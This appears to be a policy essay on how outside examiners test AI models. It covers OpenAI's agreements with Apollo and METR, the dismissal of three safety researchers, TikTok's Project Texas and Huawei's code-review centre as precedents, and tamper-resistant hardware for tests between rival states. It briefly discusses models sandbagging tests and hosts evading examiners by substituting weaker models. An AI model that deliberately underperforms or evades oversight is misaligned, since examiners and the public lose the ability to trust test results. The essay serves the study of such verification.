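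Apollo plans to publish two reports on OpenAI, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Both will list questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to cut material simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule would be hard to enforce, because most unfavourable findings would rest on confidential evidence and OpenAI could cite confidentiality as its reason. Apollo also has the right to explain how a cut weakens the report, which seems more useful because it doesn't require anyone to prove a motive.

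Mother Jones objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each of its four examiners and in many cases approves the individual members of their teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection still holds. If terms vary, readers have to study each examiner's agreement before they can compare reports.

The law could set standard terms instead of leaving them to private negotiation. CNBC reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. A licensing authority could require every examiner's contract to include the same counter-rights, which a small non-profit may not be able to obtain alone.

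### Information from staff

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has an unusual rule limiting when Apollo can publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. According to Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

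The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. Since Apollo may talk only to approved employees, OpenAI could often guess who had spoken, so an engineer with something critical to report would have good reason to keep quiet.

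Readers can learn only a little from a refusal, because OpenAI might decline to confirm a statement that is false, that nobody can confirm, or that is true and embarrassing. But if Apollo reported that OpenAI had confirmed 30 statements and declined one, readers would have a reason to ask about that one.

Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the examiners, the examiners must also inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews.

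### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules for staff attracted more attention because the company had dismissed three members of its safety team a few weeks earlier. On 1 October 2026 it confirmed the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and reports that the allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

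The researchers published their own account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing ways to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The three also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model (Geo News, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, 2026).

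They warned in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside examiners and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company didn't want a public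 back and forth.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its findings. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee assigned to brief an examiner can still share something the rules forbid. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is evidence against that, but the limits on staff contact in Apollo's terms suggest the company had become cautious about informal conversations.

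Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make employees less willing to talk to examiners. Balesni said some former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones. His account is second-hand, but even an unconfirmed risk could discourage staff from talking. With a written list of what they may tell examiners, employees would know what they could safely say, and a company that dismissed someone could point to the rule that person had broken.

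### When the reader is a foreign government

A foreign government reading a redacted public report has less reason to accept the examiner's judgment. An American reader can weigh METR's record of criticising companies it works with, but a rival government also has to consider that the US government might pressure an American examiner. That pressure would not appear in any list of redaction categories. The rival government would probably give most weight to evidence it could reproduce, such as benchmark scores for models it can access through an ordinary account. It might also suspect that an alarming finding is a boast, because a claim that a company has doubled its rate of progress could intimidate competitors.

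Such a reader can learn from the redactions themselves. A table of removed evidence shows which subjects the company considers valuable, and a rival who reads METR's statement that it saw no serious bottlenecks would not expect Anthropic to slow down soon. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is stronger here, since a government could spend far more money following up a hint than most companies could. The host might then also want to restrict the examiner's explanations of the redactions, even though other readers depend on those explanations.

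If the foreign government's own institute carries out the test, redaction does little to keep the findings from that government. The host can remove a paragraph from the public version, but the examiners have already seen the evidence and will tell their superiors. To withhold something, the host has to limit in advance what the examiners see and which staff they meet. The visiting institute should therefore negotiate harder over access and interviews than over the published text.

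The counter-rights would also work differently. A government that publicly disputes a redaction starts a diplomatic quarrel, and many people would doubt its motives as much as the host's. After a silent exit, the government would know that the host had ended the test and might assume the worst.

The two sides could avoid some of this by agreeing on the form of the public statement before the test. It might list ten questions, with "yes", "no", "could not determine" or "host declined to release" as the only possible answers. The statement would contain too little detail to help a competitor, and neither side could drop a question after learning the answer.

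## TikTok's Project Texas and the review of a foreign company's code

A government that doubts a foreign company's reports can ask for an inspection of the product. TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, offered the United States such an inspection in a plan called Project Texas. Britain had set up a similar one in 2010 for equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Both dealt mainly with ordinary software, but as in AI tests, the examiner has to judge a secret product that keeps changing.

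### The problem and the design

TikTok has about 170 million monthly users in the United States, and its ultimate parent, ByteDance, is based in China. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business. ByteDance went to court, and the two sides paused the case in 2021 to negotiate. *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023) lists three worries that dominated the negotiations: that China could obtain data on American users, that it could influence what they watched, and that the software might contain security holes. TikTok submitted its last draft agreement in August 2022.

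Under the plan, a separate US unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would handle Americans' private data and decide which videos broke the rules. Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would store the data and run the US platform on its servers. It would also inspect the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. TikTok estimated that the unit would cost $1.5 billion to set up and $700 million to $1 billion a year to run.

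TikTok's role was like that of the host in an AI test, and Oracle's was like that of the examiner. The main difference is that TikTok's product would run on Oracle's own computers, and an AI developer would be reluctant to let an examiner run its model that way.

### One change to the recommendation code

Suppose a ByteDance engineer in Beijing wants TikTok to favour videos that people watch twice. The recommendation engine picks out candidate videos for each user, then scores and ranks them with machine-learning models. The engineer's change would reach American users in four steps:

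1. ByteDance sends the new source code to a "transparency centre", a secure site that Oracle operates. The US platform keeps running the old version.
2. Oracle and an independent inspector check the code for malicious instructions, security flaws and problems with recommendations. If they find signs of a critical threat, Oracle has one day to notify USDS, the government and an outside monitor.
3. Oracle compiles the approved code, which means translating it into a program that computers can run, and adds a digital signature. Software without the signature can't run.
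4. USDS deploys the new recommendation engine on Oracle's servers. If the change also affects the phone app, Oracle delivers the update to Apple's and Google's app stores.

Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center* is the source for the compiling in the third step. Who compiles the code matters because a company that compiles its own software can show inspectors one version and run another. If Oracle does the compiling, ByteDance has much less opportunity to do this.

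### What TikTok built

The government never signed the agreement, but TikTok went ahead with parts of it. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) compares the plan with what existed in May 2024. Perault relied entirely on TikTok's account, and the university centre he directed received some of its funding from TikTok.

| Part of the plan | In place by May 2024 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
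| Separate US unit | More than 2,000 employees, physically separate from the rest of TikTok | Independent board; government checks on new staff |
| US data | All US users on a version running at Oracle | Deletion of all older US data held abroad, and an audit to confirm it |
| Code review | Oracle reviewing code at centres in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia | Three more inspection firms; an extra layer of monitoring software around the app |
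| Oversight | Oracle able to stop all data flows, which would shut the app down | Government review of Oracle's findings; a compliance monitor; a yearly audit |

Several of the missing parts needed the government's cooperation. For example, TikTok says it had nominated directors for the board, but the government hadn't approved them. Oracle was also reviewing code without an agreed process for reporting its findings to the government, which defeated much of the review's purpose.

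The code review grew slowly. According to a timeline from TikTok, Oracle began reviewing the app's code in August 2022, and the first centre opened in January 2023. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Will ‘Soon’ Grant Oracle Full Access to Code, Algorithm* (2023) shows that Oracle still did not have full access in May 2023. By February 2025, TikTok (2025) said that Oracle and other inspectors could see all the source code, including the recommendation algorithms. Net Influencer cites a figure of more than 100 analysts at five centres.

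### The government's objections

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued, arguing that its proposed agreement would have dealt with the dangers while restricting speech less. David Newman, the second-highest official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, explained in a sworn declaration why the government had rejected the agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) reprints his declaration with some passages blacked out.

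Newman's best-known objection is that the volume of TikTok's code makes perfect review impossible. ByteDance told the government in 2022 that the source code had 2 billion lines, about 40 times Newman's figure for Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code stayed the same, and ByteDance updates it regularly.

TikTok replied that the agreement required Oracle to finish its first review within 180 days, and that Oracle could speed up the work with standard industry methods. To meet that deadline, Oracle would have to review about 11 million lines of code a day, or 111,000 for each of a hundred analysts, so automated tools would have to do nearly all the reading. Such tools are good at finding familiar kinds of mistakes, but they would probably miss a ranking rule that subtly favours one side of a political argument.

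The volume of code is a weaker objection than it seems, because nobody reviews large software perfectly, and after the first pass a reviewer can concentrate on the lines that have changed. The engineer's change might be only 50 lines long, which a skilled analyst could read in an afternoon, though someone would still have to work out how those lines affect the rest of the program.

Newman's objection about how people use the software is much stronger. TikTok lets employees manually boost a video so that more people see it, which it calls "heating". Viewers can't tell when a video has been boosted. The company uses heating for ordinary commercial reasons, but the same feature could spread videos chosen by the Chinese government. An inspector who read every line of the code would learn that heating exists and how it works, but not why an employee boosted a particular video.

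Watching what the app recommends wouldn't reliably reveal interference either. Suppose someone cuts the share of recommended videos about a sensitive subject from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Even if each recommendation were independent, an inspector would need about 35,000 recommendations from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. And the drop might only mean that people had lost interest in the subject. Newman likewise notes that videos critical of American policy might spread because Americans liked them or because Beijing had asked for it.

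Data transfers were similarly hard to review. The agreement would still have let some information flow to China, including engineering data and business figures. Oracle could have seen the data leave, but Newman knew of no way for it to tell a legitimate transfer from a harmful one.

These gaps led Newman to his broadest objection, that such an agreement needs a baseline of trust, which ByteDance lacked. The inspections were supposed to make trust less necessary, but they could do that only for things Oracle was able to check. Oracle could not check why a video was boosted or what ByteDance discussed with Chinese officials.

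### What the courts decided

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the law on 6 December 2024 in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland*. The judges treated the argument over Oracle's review as a matter of judgment, not fact. The government didn't deny that Oracle could use standard methods or that the agreement set a 180-day deadline, but it doubted that the review would be good enough. The judges thought that courts shouldn't overrule the government on a question of national security, and said the result would be the same even if they resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favour.

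TikTok and the government also disagreed about the shutdown power. TikTok said the government could use it if TikTok deployed unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data, and called it a remedy of unparalleled magnitude for an agreement of this kind. The government replied that these conditions were too narrow and that it couldn't monitor TikTok well enough to know when they were met.

The government also acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied on ByteDance's conduct in other countries and on a prediction that the company would try to comply if Beijing asked. The appeals court accepted this as an informed judgment.

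The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It relied on the danger to users' data, and held that the government had latitude in choosing a solution, so alternatives such as TikTok's proposed agreement didn't change the result. Neither court held a trial on the technical merits of Oracle's review, so the rulings are poor evidence about how well code review can work. But they show that a government can lawfully reject an inspection scheme because it distrusts the company, without proving that the inspection would fail.

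### The joint venture of 2026

President Trump delayed enforcement of the ban and approved the outline of a sale in September 2025. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began in January 2026. American and global investors hold 80.1 per cent of it, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026), and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent. The joint venture handles data security and content moderation, but Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reports that TikTok's existing US companies still run advertising, marketing and e-commerce.

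The announcement, posted on the investment firm Silver Lake's website, gives Oracle much the same job as before. The recommendation algorithm will sit in Oracle's US cloud, and Oracle will help the joint venture continuously review and validate source code. Fortune (2026) says the arrangement looks a lot like the plan ByteDance proposed years ago. Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture* reports that the joint venture's chief executive and security chief both came from TikTok.

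The ownership of TikTok's American business has changed far more than the inspection of its code. The new ownership addresses part of Newman's objection, because ByteDance no longer controls the company that decides what American users may post. But Oracle now owns 15 per cent of the business it helps to inspect, so while it has good reason to want the software to be secure, it has less reason to announce a serious flaw.

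The joint venture also plans to retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on US user data. This goes further than reading the code, because the algorithm's behaviour depends partly on numbers learned in training, which nobody can interpret by reading them. Some hidden preference could survive if the engineers adjust ByteDance's trained models. Training new models from scratch would remove whatever the old ones had learned, but not any bias in the code or in the choice of training goal. The announcement doesn't specify which method the engineers will use.

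White House officials said in September 2025 that Oracle would license a copy of the algorithm, according to Fortune's *Larry Ellison’s Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025). After the January announcement, Trivium China found that it also still wasn't fully clear who owned the algorithm. If ByteDance keeps ownership and supplies new versions, Oracle will keep receiving foreign updates as before.

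Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported that critics were calling Oracle's role a rerun of a flawed plan before the deal closed. US Senator Ed Markey later wrote to the joint venture and to Oracle, again raising the problem of 2 billion lines of code. According to Markey's office, Oracle refused repeated requests to brief his staff on its role. Outsiders therefore know that a review takes place, but not how many changes Oracle examines, how long the review takes or whether Oracle has ever rejected a change.

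### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Britain's experience with Huawei is much better documented because an oversight board published yearly reports. Huawei equipment was already in British phone and broadband networks when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, decided which products they examined, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

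British officials approved the building for sensitive work, and Huawei approved it to hold all of the company's source code. The arrangement is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a company can let people cleared by a foreign government study its most valuable files for years under agreed controls.

The staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators in 2018 alone. But they couldn't show that the code they had read was the code in use. Huawei compiled its software in China and shipped the finished programs, known as binaries, to Britain. To check a binary, the centre had to compile the source code itself and compare the result with Huawei's version. The two could differ, as long as the staff could explain the differences.

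This check, called binary equivalence, kept failing for mundane reasons. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, that some of its tools could produce different output from the same input, and that components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. Huawei did produce a repeatable build of one broadband product, but British operators couldn't deploy it because they didn't have the versions of other software it depended on. The board concluded that it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment.

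The NCSC didn't believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects. But a disorderly build process still makes sabotage harder to detect, because an inspector may easily overlook one malicious difference among hundreds of innocent ones.

Huawei later made progress. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported that eight product builds had met the standard during 2020. Huawei also promised to provide matching builds for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. A matching build proves that the inspectors read the right code, but the code may still be bad, and the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software in 2020.

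By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. New American sanctions had limited the technology Huawei could use, and the NCSC feared that the agency could no longer give sufficient assurance about some products. The sanctions also made obsolete some of what the centre had learned over ten years about how to inspect Huawei's equipment.

Project Texas avoided the matching problem by having Oracle compile the code. Huawei could in principle have let the centre do the same, but for most products the centre had no build process that worked outside Huawei's own offices.

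### From reading code to testing weights

An examiner of an AI model can use several of these methods on the software around it. Filters, system prompts and inference code are all readable and probably far shorter than 2 billion lines. An examiner who compiles the inference code from source can be reasonably sure which program is running. The examiners in the Gemini evaluation couldn't inspect all of Google's code, which put them in roughly the same position as the staff in Banbury.

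Matching the tested version to the one in use is easier for model weights than for source code. Weights aren't compiled, so the two files should be identical, and hashes or cryptographic proofs can help show that they are.

Even after confirming that a weight file is the right one, an examiner doesn't know what the model will do. A programmer can read a line of recommendation code that favors videos people watch twice and roughly predict its effect. A model's weight is a number such as 0.0137, and its effect depends on billions of other weights. No one can read through a weight file and certify that it contains no hidden loyalty or dangerous skill, so the examiner has to test the model.

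Updates to a model are also harder to check than updates to code. When a ByteDance engineer changes 50 lines of code, a reviewer can concentrate on those lines. Further training may slightly change most of a model's weights, and a list of the differences would be as unreadable as the original file. The examiner therefore has to test each new version, which is easier with continuing access.

The host could still adopt the rule that nothing new runs until the examiner has approved it. This might delay code by a few days, but it would delay a model tested to Charnock and colleagues' standard by at least four weeks, and many developers would probably refuse to wait that long.

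The joint venture's plan to retrain TikTok's algorithm suggests another option when nobody can read the weights, which is to replace them with new ones trained under supervision. This may be practical for a recommendation system, but it is far less practical for a leading AI model, because training costs so much and the examiner would need to see the host's training data and methods.

Newman's point about heating applies to AI with little change. An examiner can find out through testing that a model can write persuasive propaganda, and through code review that the host can alter the system prompt, but neither method shows what the host's staff will later ask the model to write. An examiner worried about that needs records of how the host uses the model, and would have to trust that the records are complete.

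## When the host and the examiner are rival states

Project Texas relied on an American inspector, and American courts settled the dispute over it. Rival states have no inspector or court that both accept. The host may suspect that the examiners have come to steal the weights or study its developers' methods. The examiners' government may suspect that the host is staging the evaluation or collecting the examiners' test questions.

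The chips are also a problem because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If an American host offers a Chinese examiner an enclave, the examiner has to trust an attestation that depends on companies under American law. A Chinese host using the same chips would worry that they might leak its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises similar doubts about the whole supply chain, including the manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to assume one would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

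Researchers have proposed equipment that two hostile governments might both accept. Most of these proposals are meant for treaties on how states train or use AI, which would require monitoring whole data centres. Testing one model is a much smaller job, since two servers with eight H100s each can hold a trillion-parameter model.

### Buying, checking and destroying the machine

If neither side trusts a machine that the other brings, they could buy one together. Ideas from several papers combine into a procedure like this:

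1. The two states choose an ordinary commercial server and buy twice as many GPUs as they need, 32 instead of 16, from a seller who doesn't know the purpose.
2. They put tamper-evident seals on the crates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material as a precedent for inspecting hardware.
3. Each state picks a secret number and gives the other its hash. They then reveal the numbers, and the sum determines which 16 GPUs they will use. Neither can steer the choice, because each has committed to a number before seeing the other's.
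4. Specialists from both states take the other 16 apart and look for hidden circuits.
5. Both sides watch the machine until the test is over, and then watch someone shred it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose taking apart random samples of the hardware and tracking chips from the factory to their destruction. They cite a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 32 would cost just under $1 million, which is affordable for an occasional test of a leading model. Shredding the machine after the test also means neither side has to trust the other's promise to wipe it.

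Random selection works well against widespread tampering but badly against a single altered chip. If four of the 32 GPUs contain a hidden circuit, the chance that all four escape the tear-down is only about 5 per cent. If only one GPU contains the circuit, its chance of escaping is 50 per cent. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such inspections can't protect a system that a single altered part can compromise.

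The specialists might also fail to recognise a tampered chip. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image such a chip without destroying it, and are unsure whether even destructive methods would reveal the whole design. The specialists would also need to compare the chip with its true design, which the chipmaker has strong reasons to keep secret.

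Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on chips from different suppliers. If an American and a Chinese processor produced the same score, neither country's chipmaker could easily have faked it. But the comparison wouldn't reveal a chip that secretly stored data, and someone would have to adapt the host's code to the second processor.

### Simple devices and nested rooms

A simple monitoring device is easier to check than a GPU. Baker and colleagues want both states to use the same monitoring devices, with open designs that are as simple as possible. Each side would scan the devices and take a random sample apart. Watching a cable takes little computing power, so the devices can use older chips, which specialists can image reliably. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused effort.

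Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe one such device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It works in three steps:

1. It replaces the parts of each message's header where someone could hide information, using random numbers that the two sides generate together, and evens out the timing.
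2. It hashes the contents of each message and sends the examiner only the hash.
3. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the host a copy of everything the examiner receives.

The host can therefore check that only hashes leave, and neither side has to trust the other's processor. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for materials. Someone would also have to watch the building for hidden transmitters and extra cables, a task they leave to others.

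A test site could use the same splitter on the one cable that carries results out of the room. Both sides would then have identical records of what left.

Baker and colleagues also propose dividing control of the building between the host and the examiner. The examiner supplies, guards and operates the computers in an inner room, so it has good reason to trust the results. The host controls an outer room, where it blocks radio signals, checks the cables and searches everyone who leaves. The weights are on the examiner's machine, but the machine can't leave or transmit. This answers most of the objections to letting examiners bring their own hardware, although Baker and colleagues still list building such sites as an open challenge.

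The host could learn something from the electricity it supplies. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that readings of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can reveal data even from an enclave. The examiner could respond by running the machine from its own batteries. Escorts are another risk. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously, but an escort who can see the examiner's screen can read the questions, so escorts should stay in the outer room.

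### A site in a third country

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states build, maintain and secure. Inspectors from both would check the building and watch the hardware being installed. Cameras and other sensors would then monitor it for tampering. A test there would run much as it does in an enclave.

The location matters because a state that abandons the arrangement might seize whatever is on its own territory. Using a site in a third country reduces that danger but adds a government that may spy for itself or give in to pressure from one side. The host must also let its weights leave the country, even if only in encrypted form. Singapore would at least have people who understand the procedure, since its institute took part in the Gemini evaluation.

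Harack and colleagues think a scheme like this could verify rules on data centres within a few years, given serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious about the site, which it says might require years of collaboration and possibly new construction. A single test could probably start sooner because it would need only one well-guarded room, but the doubts about the chips would be the same.

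The two states could also leave the testing to a third party. Baker and colleagues think a host would more easily trust a third party's good faith, but that this arrangement might take longer to set up and be less effective. As a compromise, they suggest a national office could hire citizens of third countries to interview the host's staff.

### State A invites state B

Suppose state A invites examiners from state B to confirm that a model can't help someone make a particular nerve agent. The examiners ask their questions, and the model answers none of them correctly.

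| Setup | What B can report | A's easiest way to stage the result | What A learns about the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Whatever answered under the model's name failed | Send B's requests to a weaker model | Everything |
| Isolated room with A's machine | The model on the machine failed, even after whatever retraining B had time for | Load a weaker model before B arrives | Everything, if the machine secretly records it |
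| Enclave in A's data centre | According to the attestation, a file with a certain hash failed | Supply a weaker file | Nothing, unless A attacks the hardware |
| Jointly controlled site | A file with a certain hash failed, on a machine that both sides guarded | Supply a weaker file | Very little, if the chips are honest |

Better hardware makes it harder for A to read the questions or falsify the answers, but A can still supply the wrong model. The simplest substitute is an older version. With more effort, A could train a model on data stripped of everything about nerve agents. B could then fine-tune that model for weeks and honestly report that it found nothing.

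B therefore also needs evidence about which model A uses. If A's data centres had devices like the one Cankaya and colleagues describe, B could pick recorded messages at random and have A show, at a neutral site, that the declared model produced them. If A had falsified one record in a thousand, B would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting this by checking 3,200 records. These checks would cover only the data centres A had declared.

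A would find it much harder to explain away a success. But if A wanted to intimidate B, it could fake a success over an interface by having its own chemists write the answers.

### What B's questions reveal

B's best questions are about the steps where most attempts to produce the agent fail. If A reads them, it learns which steps B's experts consider hardest and perhaps how they would complete them. Harack makes a similar point about biological weapons, where a test may itself require dangerous knowledge.

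The damage depends on what A already knows. If both states once made nerve agents, A probably learns little from the questions. If only B did, its examiners would give A a list of the hard steps, which might do more to spread the weapon than the model would.

B could hide each real question among nine decoys, but the test would need ten times as many questions, and A's chemists might still recognise the real ones. B could instead use only published chemistry, or harmless problems that need similar skills, but the model's failure would be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability that worries B.

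Secrecy also weakens B's best tool against sandbagging, which is to train the model on a correct solution to the task being tested. Here the solution would be instructions for part of a chemical weapon, which B won't want to bring into A's building. Training on a harmless task might not reveal sandbagging limited to this skill. B could use the real solution at a jointly controlled site, but only if it trusted the chips there not to leak it.

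### Models that anyone can download

B doesn't need an invitation if the developer publishes the weights. As Hurel and colleagues note, anyone can then download, run, fine-tune or inspect the model. The American institute CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek at home in this way. B can keep its questions and worked solutions in its own classified rooms, take as long as it likes, and be sure that it has the same file as everyone else. Other countries can download that file and repeat any test that doesn't depend on secret questions.

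Some states need hosting more than others. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while the strongest American models are closed. The United States can therefore study much of China's work without permission, but a Chinese institute would need an invitation to study GPT-6 Astra in the same depth. China would also have less to offer in return for a visit, because its developers have already published their weights. A government that wanted something to trade might encourage its developers to publish less, which would make their models harder for everyone to test.

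OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, and Meta those of Llama 4 Maverick. But a developer that publishes one model may keep a stronger one private, and the service it sells may use filters and system prompts that aren't in the download.

CAISI's role also shows why a rival might reject a particular examiner. Hurel and colleagues report that in 2025 the US government directed it to assess "adversaries' AI systems" for security flaws, malign foreign influence and backdoors. China would have good reason to treat visitors from such an institute as opponents.

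### How much a voluntary test proves

The argument for voluntary tests is that they are an easy way to begin. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, lists building international trust and deterring misuse among the possible purposes of verification. The tests would also give both sides practice. Harack and colleagues point out that work on equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet facility began years before the 1987 treaty under which it was used.

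A sceptic would reply that A chose the model, the date and the building, and wouldn't have invited B if it expected to be caught. How much this matters depends on two things: how often the test would miss a real ability, and how willing a host with something to hide would be to invite examiners. If the model fails every question, B should revise its odds that the model has the ability as follows:

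new odds = old odds × (g / h) × m

Here g is the chance that a host whose model has the ability would invite B, h is the chance that a host whose model lacks it would invite B, and m is the chance that the test misses the ability.

Suppose B starts at even odds that A has something to hide. If the test misses the ability 20 per cent of the time, and a host with something to hide is half as likely to invite B as one without, a clean result changes the odds to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or a probability of about 9 per cent. If A can easily stage the test, the miss rate m might be 95 per cent. A host with something to hide would then have no reason to hesitate about inviting B, so g would equal h, and a clean result would lower B's estimate only from 50 to 49 per cent.

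Agreeing to an undemanding test is therefore a useful signal only if the test would be damaging to a host with something to hide. The sceptic is right about an afternoon of questions through A's interface, but much less right about a month of testing at a jointly controlled site.

B can make the results more informative by taking some of the choices away from A. For example, A could list ten versions of its models with a hash for each, and the two states could pick one using the same procedure that selected the GPUs. A would then have to doctor all ten to be sure of passing, although it could still leave its strongest model off the list.

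A could also refuse the test. Under a treaty, other states can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues give nuclear non-proliferation as an example. If the test is voluntary, A can cite trade secrets and withdraw the invitation, and B can't tell whether A was protecting its secrets or expected its model to fail.
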